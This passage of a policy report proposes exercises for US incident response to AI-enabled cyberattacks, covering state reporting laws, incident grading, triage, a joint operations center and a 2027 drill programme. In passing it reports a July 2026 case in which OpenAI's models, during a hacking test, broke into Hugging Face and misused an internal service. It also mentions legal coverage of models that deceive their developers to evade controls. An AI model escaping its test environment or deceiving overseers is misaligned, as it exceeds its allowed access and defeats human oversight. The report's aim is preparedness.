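By Thursday morning the company has written at least four reports, and none has to go to CISA. California and New York may pass reports to federal agencies but don't have to. The reports also contain little that would help a responder. Both states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. In a rehearsal, the company could send every authority the same report on the first day, with the technical signs attached. Evaluators could then time how long the report takes to reach someone who can warn other hospitals.

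Many AI-enabled incidents would not trigger either state's reporting deadline. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers thefts of a model and losses of control that injure someone, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies as one only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to break into 24 companies and each lost $100 million, the damage would total $2.4 billion, but the AI company probably would not have to report it to New York. If the model had acted alone, the duty to report would depend on whether the break-ins counted as one incident or 24.

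The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would also be hard to classify. Nobody appears to have been injured, and the models were taking a hacking test, though not one meant to provoke an escape. The start of the reporting period would be debatable too. New York counts from when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service that the models had misused broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident the next day.

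The laws also don't cover some developers, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be covered by California's law. Exercise organisers should choose which companies to invite based on the records they hold, whether or not they are legally required to report incidents.

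### Saying whether the incidents are connected

The main American plan for cyber emergencies is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. The government grades incidents on a six-level scale (summarised in Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*).

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
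| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Expected to have a measurable effect on, for example, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Expected to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan is ten years old. CISA (2023) expected to publish an update by the end of 2024. *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) came out that December as a draft for public comment, and Matthews still called it a draft in November 2026. According to SecurityWeek, CISA acknowledged in the draft that the country would need more specific plans. *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026) reports that the agency also had no response plan ready for a security incident of its own, which it disclosed in July 2026.

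The 2016 presidential directive behind the plan lets officials judge a group of related incidents together when they decide whether an emergency is "significant". Twenty yellow incidents with a common cause could therefore be rated red together on the scale and lead to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, while twenty unrelated ones might each stay with a different agency. An AI company that would have to report to New York has a reason to call its incidents separate, and an official who wants emergency money has a reason to call them one campaign, so neither should make the public judgement alone.

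Under the draft plan, the FBI leads the investigation of attackers, CISA helps victims, and intelligence officials analyse the threat, so each has part of the information. An AI company may have more, but it decides for itself when to share it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI published its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, 52 days after it began its response. That is a reasonable time for an investigation, but too late for a bank deciding on the first morning whether to disconnect the model.

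A workable compromise would be for each organisation to announce its own facts immediately, while one named official alone says whether the incidents are connected, how confident the government is, and when the next update will come. Letting the government and the companies each speak for themselves is quick but likely to produce contradictions, while having one agency speak for everyone is consistent but makes every statement wait for that agency. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that a mixture of attacks and outages may be the norm for months or years. If so, the official's correct answer will often be that some incidents are connected and others aren't.

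Exercise control could give an AI company and an agency conflicting evidence and ask each for a public statement within an hour. Evaluators would see whether either checked with the other first. The next morning, exercise control should introduce new evidence that overturns what they said, because withdrawing a mistaken claim may be harder than agreeing on the original one.

### Choosing who gets help first

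In one possible scenario, three organisations want the only free investigation team. A hospital called first, a water company serves the most people, and a small accounting firm has the only intact records of how the intruders got in. A first-come rule would send the team to the hospital, and a rule based on population would send it to the water company. If all three incidents share a cause, sending the team to the accounting firm might help everyone soonest, but a minister would struggle to defend that choice publicly.

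Nobody clearly has the authority to decide who gets help first. According to CSIS, CISA coordinates the national response but lacks clear power to direct other agencies. Private response firms answer to their clients. AI companies have scarce specialists, such as the people who can trace an attack through account records, and their contracts may promise quick support to the largest customers, who may not be the most vulnerable. When a company restricts a model to approved users, choosing whom to approve is also a form of triage.

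A rehearsal would reveal which customers companies and response firms have promised to serve first. Before the exercise starts, each company and firm could privately tell exercise control about these promises and how many cases it can handle at once. Players can then practise asking a paying customer to give up its place, since only that customer can agree to do so.

### Would a joint operations center help?

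CSIS proposes giving the Cyber Unified Coordination Group a physical operations center, with representatives from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies, and state and local governments. It argues mainly that a large AI-enabled attack would damage digital communications, so officials would have to work in person. A shared room would also make it easier for agencies to compare the evidence each one holds.

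CSIS does not include a seat for an AI company, although the first two decisions depend on what a company knows and can do. A liaison who can only phone headquarters would add little, so each company should send somebody who can order a halt. Staffing is also difficult, because filling ten seats around the clock takes 42 people working 40-hour weeks. A new center could draw experts away from the team that is supposed to spot patterns, as a coordination group did in the 2006 Cyber Storm exercise.

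Sharing a room also doesn't settle who makes decisions. CSIS recognises this and wants a lead organisation with more authority, perhaps CISA, but Congress would probably have to grant that authority. The proposal is plausible but untested. Before paying for a building, the government could borrow one for an exercise, put half the teams there, keep the other half on phones and video calls, and compare how long each half takes to link the incidents. Some staff should have to travel there during the exercise, since an emergency like the flight halt of November 2026 could strand them.

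### Objections

Competing AI companies take a legal risk when they plan together. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. AI companies have also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Their lawyers will therefore be wary of further meetings.

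Sharing signs of an attack is legally safer than restricting models, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts such sharing from antitrust law while it remains in force. Restricting models is closer to what the plaintiffs allege. If two rivals agreed during an exercise to withdraw their products together, the transcript could hurt them in court. Each company should therefore make that decision separately and tell only the government. Organisers could keep prices, release dates and training plans off the agenda, and ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it objects. These steps reduce the risk, but a private plaintiff can still sue.

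Secrecy is a second difficulty. A public report on how long a company takes to shut off a model would interest attackers, and a company won't want rivals to see its customer list. Organisers can use fictional customers to protect the list, and they can publish timings and the number of faults while withholding how each fault works until somebody fixes it. Both state laws similarly exempt incident reports from public records requests but require anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Too much secrecy is also harmful, as when England's local councils did not learn of Exercise Alice for six years.

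AI companies may also use joint exercises to shape policy. They already plan privately for the laws that might follow a disaster, and a company that helps write the scenario can make its preferred law look necessary. Leaving the companies out would be worse, because nobody else has their records. Officials should write the scenario, and a body that neither sells AI nor organised the exercise, such as GAO, should write the after-action report. Companies could correct factual errors in the report and publish their disagreements, but not edit its recommendations.

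Small utilities may get nothing from an exercise built around the US government and a few AI companies. CSIS notes that some threat-sharing bodies now charge membership fees after funding cuts, and that not every database of known threats is free, so small organisations already have less information. Organisers should reserve places for them, pay for their staff time, and let them join remotely for half a day. The exercise also needs them to test whether people outside a large bank's security team can understand the warnings.

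### A one-year programme

The following programme for the United States is an untested proposal. CISA could host it, and an independent team could score it. Each drill would test one link that the national exercise in October depends on.

| 2027 | What the players do | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | Officials phone AI companies' emergency contacts at unannounced hours | Nine calls in ten reach, within 15 minutes, somebody who can start a halt |
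| March | Companies write every report that one fictional event requires | The facts match, and CISA has them within 24 hours |
| April | Each company separately restricts a test copy of a model that has fictional hospitals among its customers | The hospitals keep their service, and evaluators know how long the decision took |
| May | Two companies and the police match an attacker's planted accounts | They find the match within a working day |
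| June | About 20 organisations, a third of them small, play a half-day functional exercise | Every victim gets help or a prompt refusal |
| July–September | Owners correct the faults, and organisers repeat the drills that failed | The same fault does not recur |
| October | National exercise lasting two and a half days, with its version drawn at random | Scores for linking, ownership, duplicated requests and public statements |
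| December | Organisers publish results and corrective actions | Each action has an owner, a deadline and a date for retesting |

New York's law makes the first drill easier because it requires large developers to give the state a main contact and two substitutes. These contacts may be compliance lawyers, and calling them would show whether any of them can reach an engineer at night.

The four drills from January to May take little staff time. If 20 organisations each assign three people for two hours a drill, the total is 480 hours, or 60 working days, compared with 500 working days for a national exercise with 200 players. GridEx should return in November 2027 if it keeps to its two-year cycle, so holding the national exercise in October would leave utilities very little time between the two. Organisers could instead ask E-ISAC to add an AI company and a shared-model failure to GridEx.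 Utilities would then avoid a second exercise, but the power sector's version could no longer be chosen at random.

Foreign governments should have a small part from the start, because a halt in California would also stop a model that German hospitals use. In the April drill, one European health ministry could try to find out from the company how long the country's hospitals would be without service. The October exercise could then include a European request for help that competes with an American one.

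Organisers should postpone the national exercise planned for October if calls still fail to reach anyone who can stop a model. Otherwise, 200 people would spend two and a half days finding a problem the organisers already knew about, and the money would do more good fixing the contact list.
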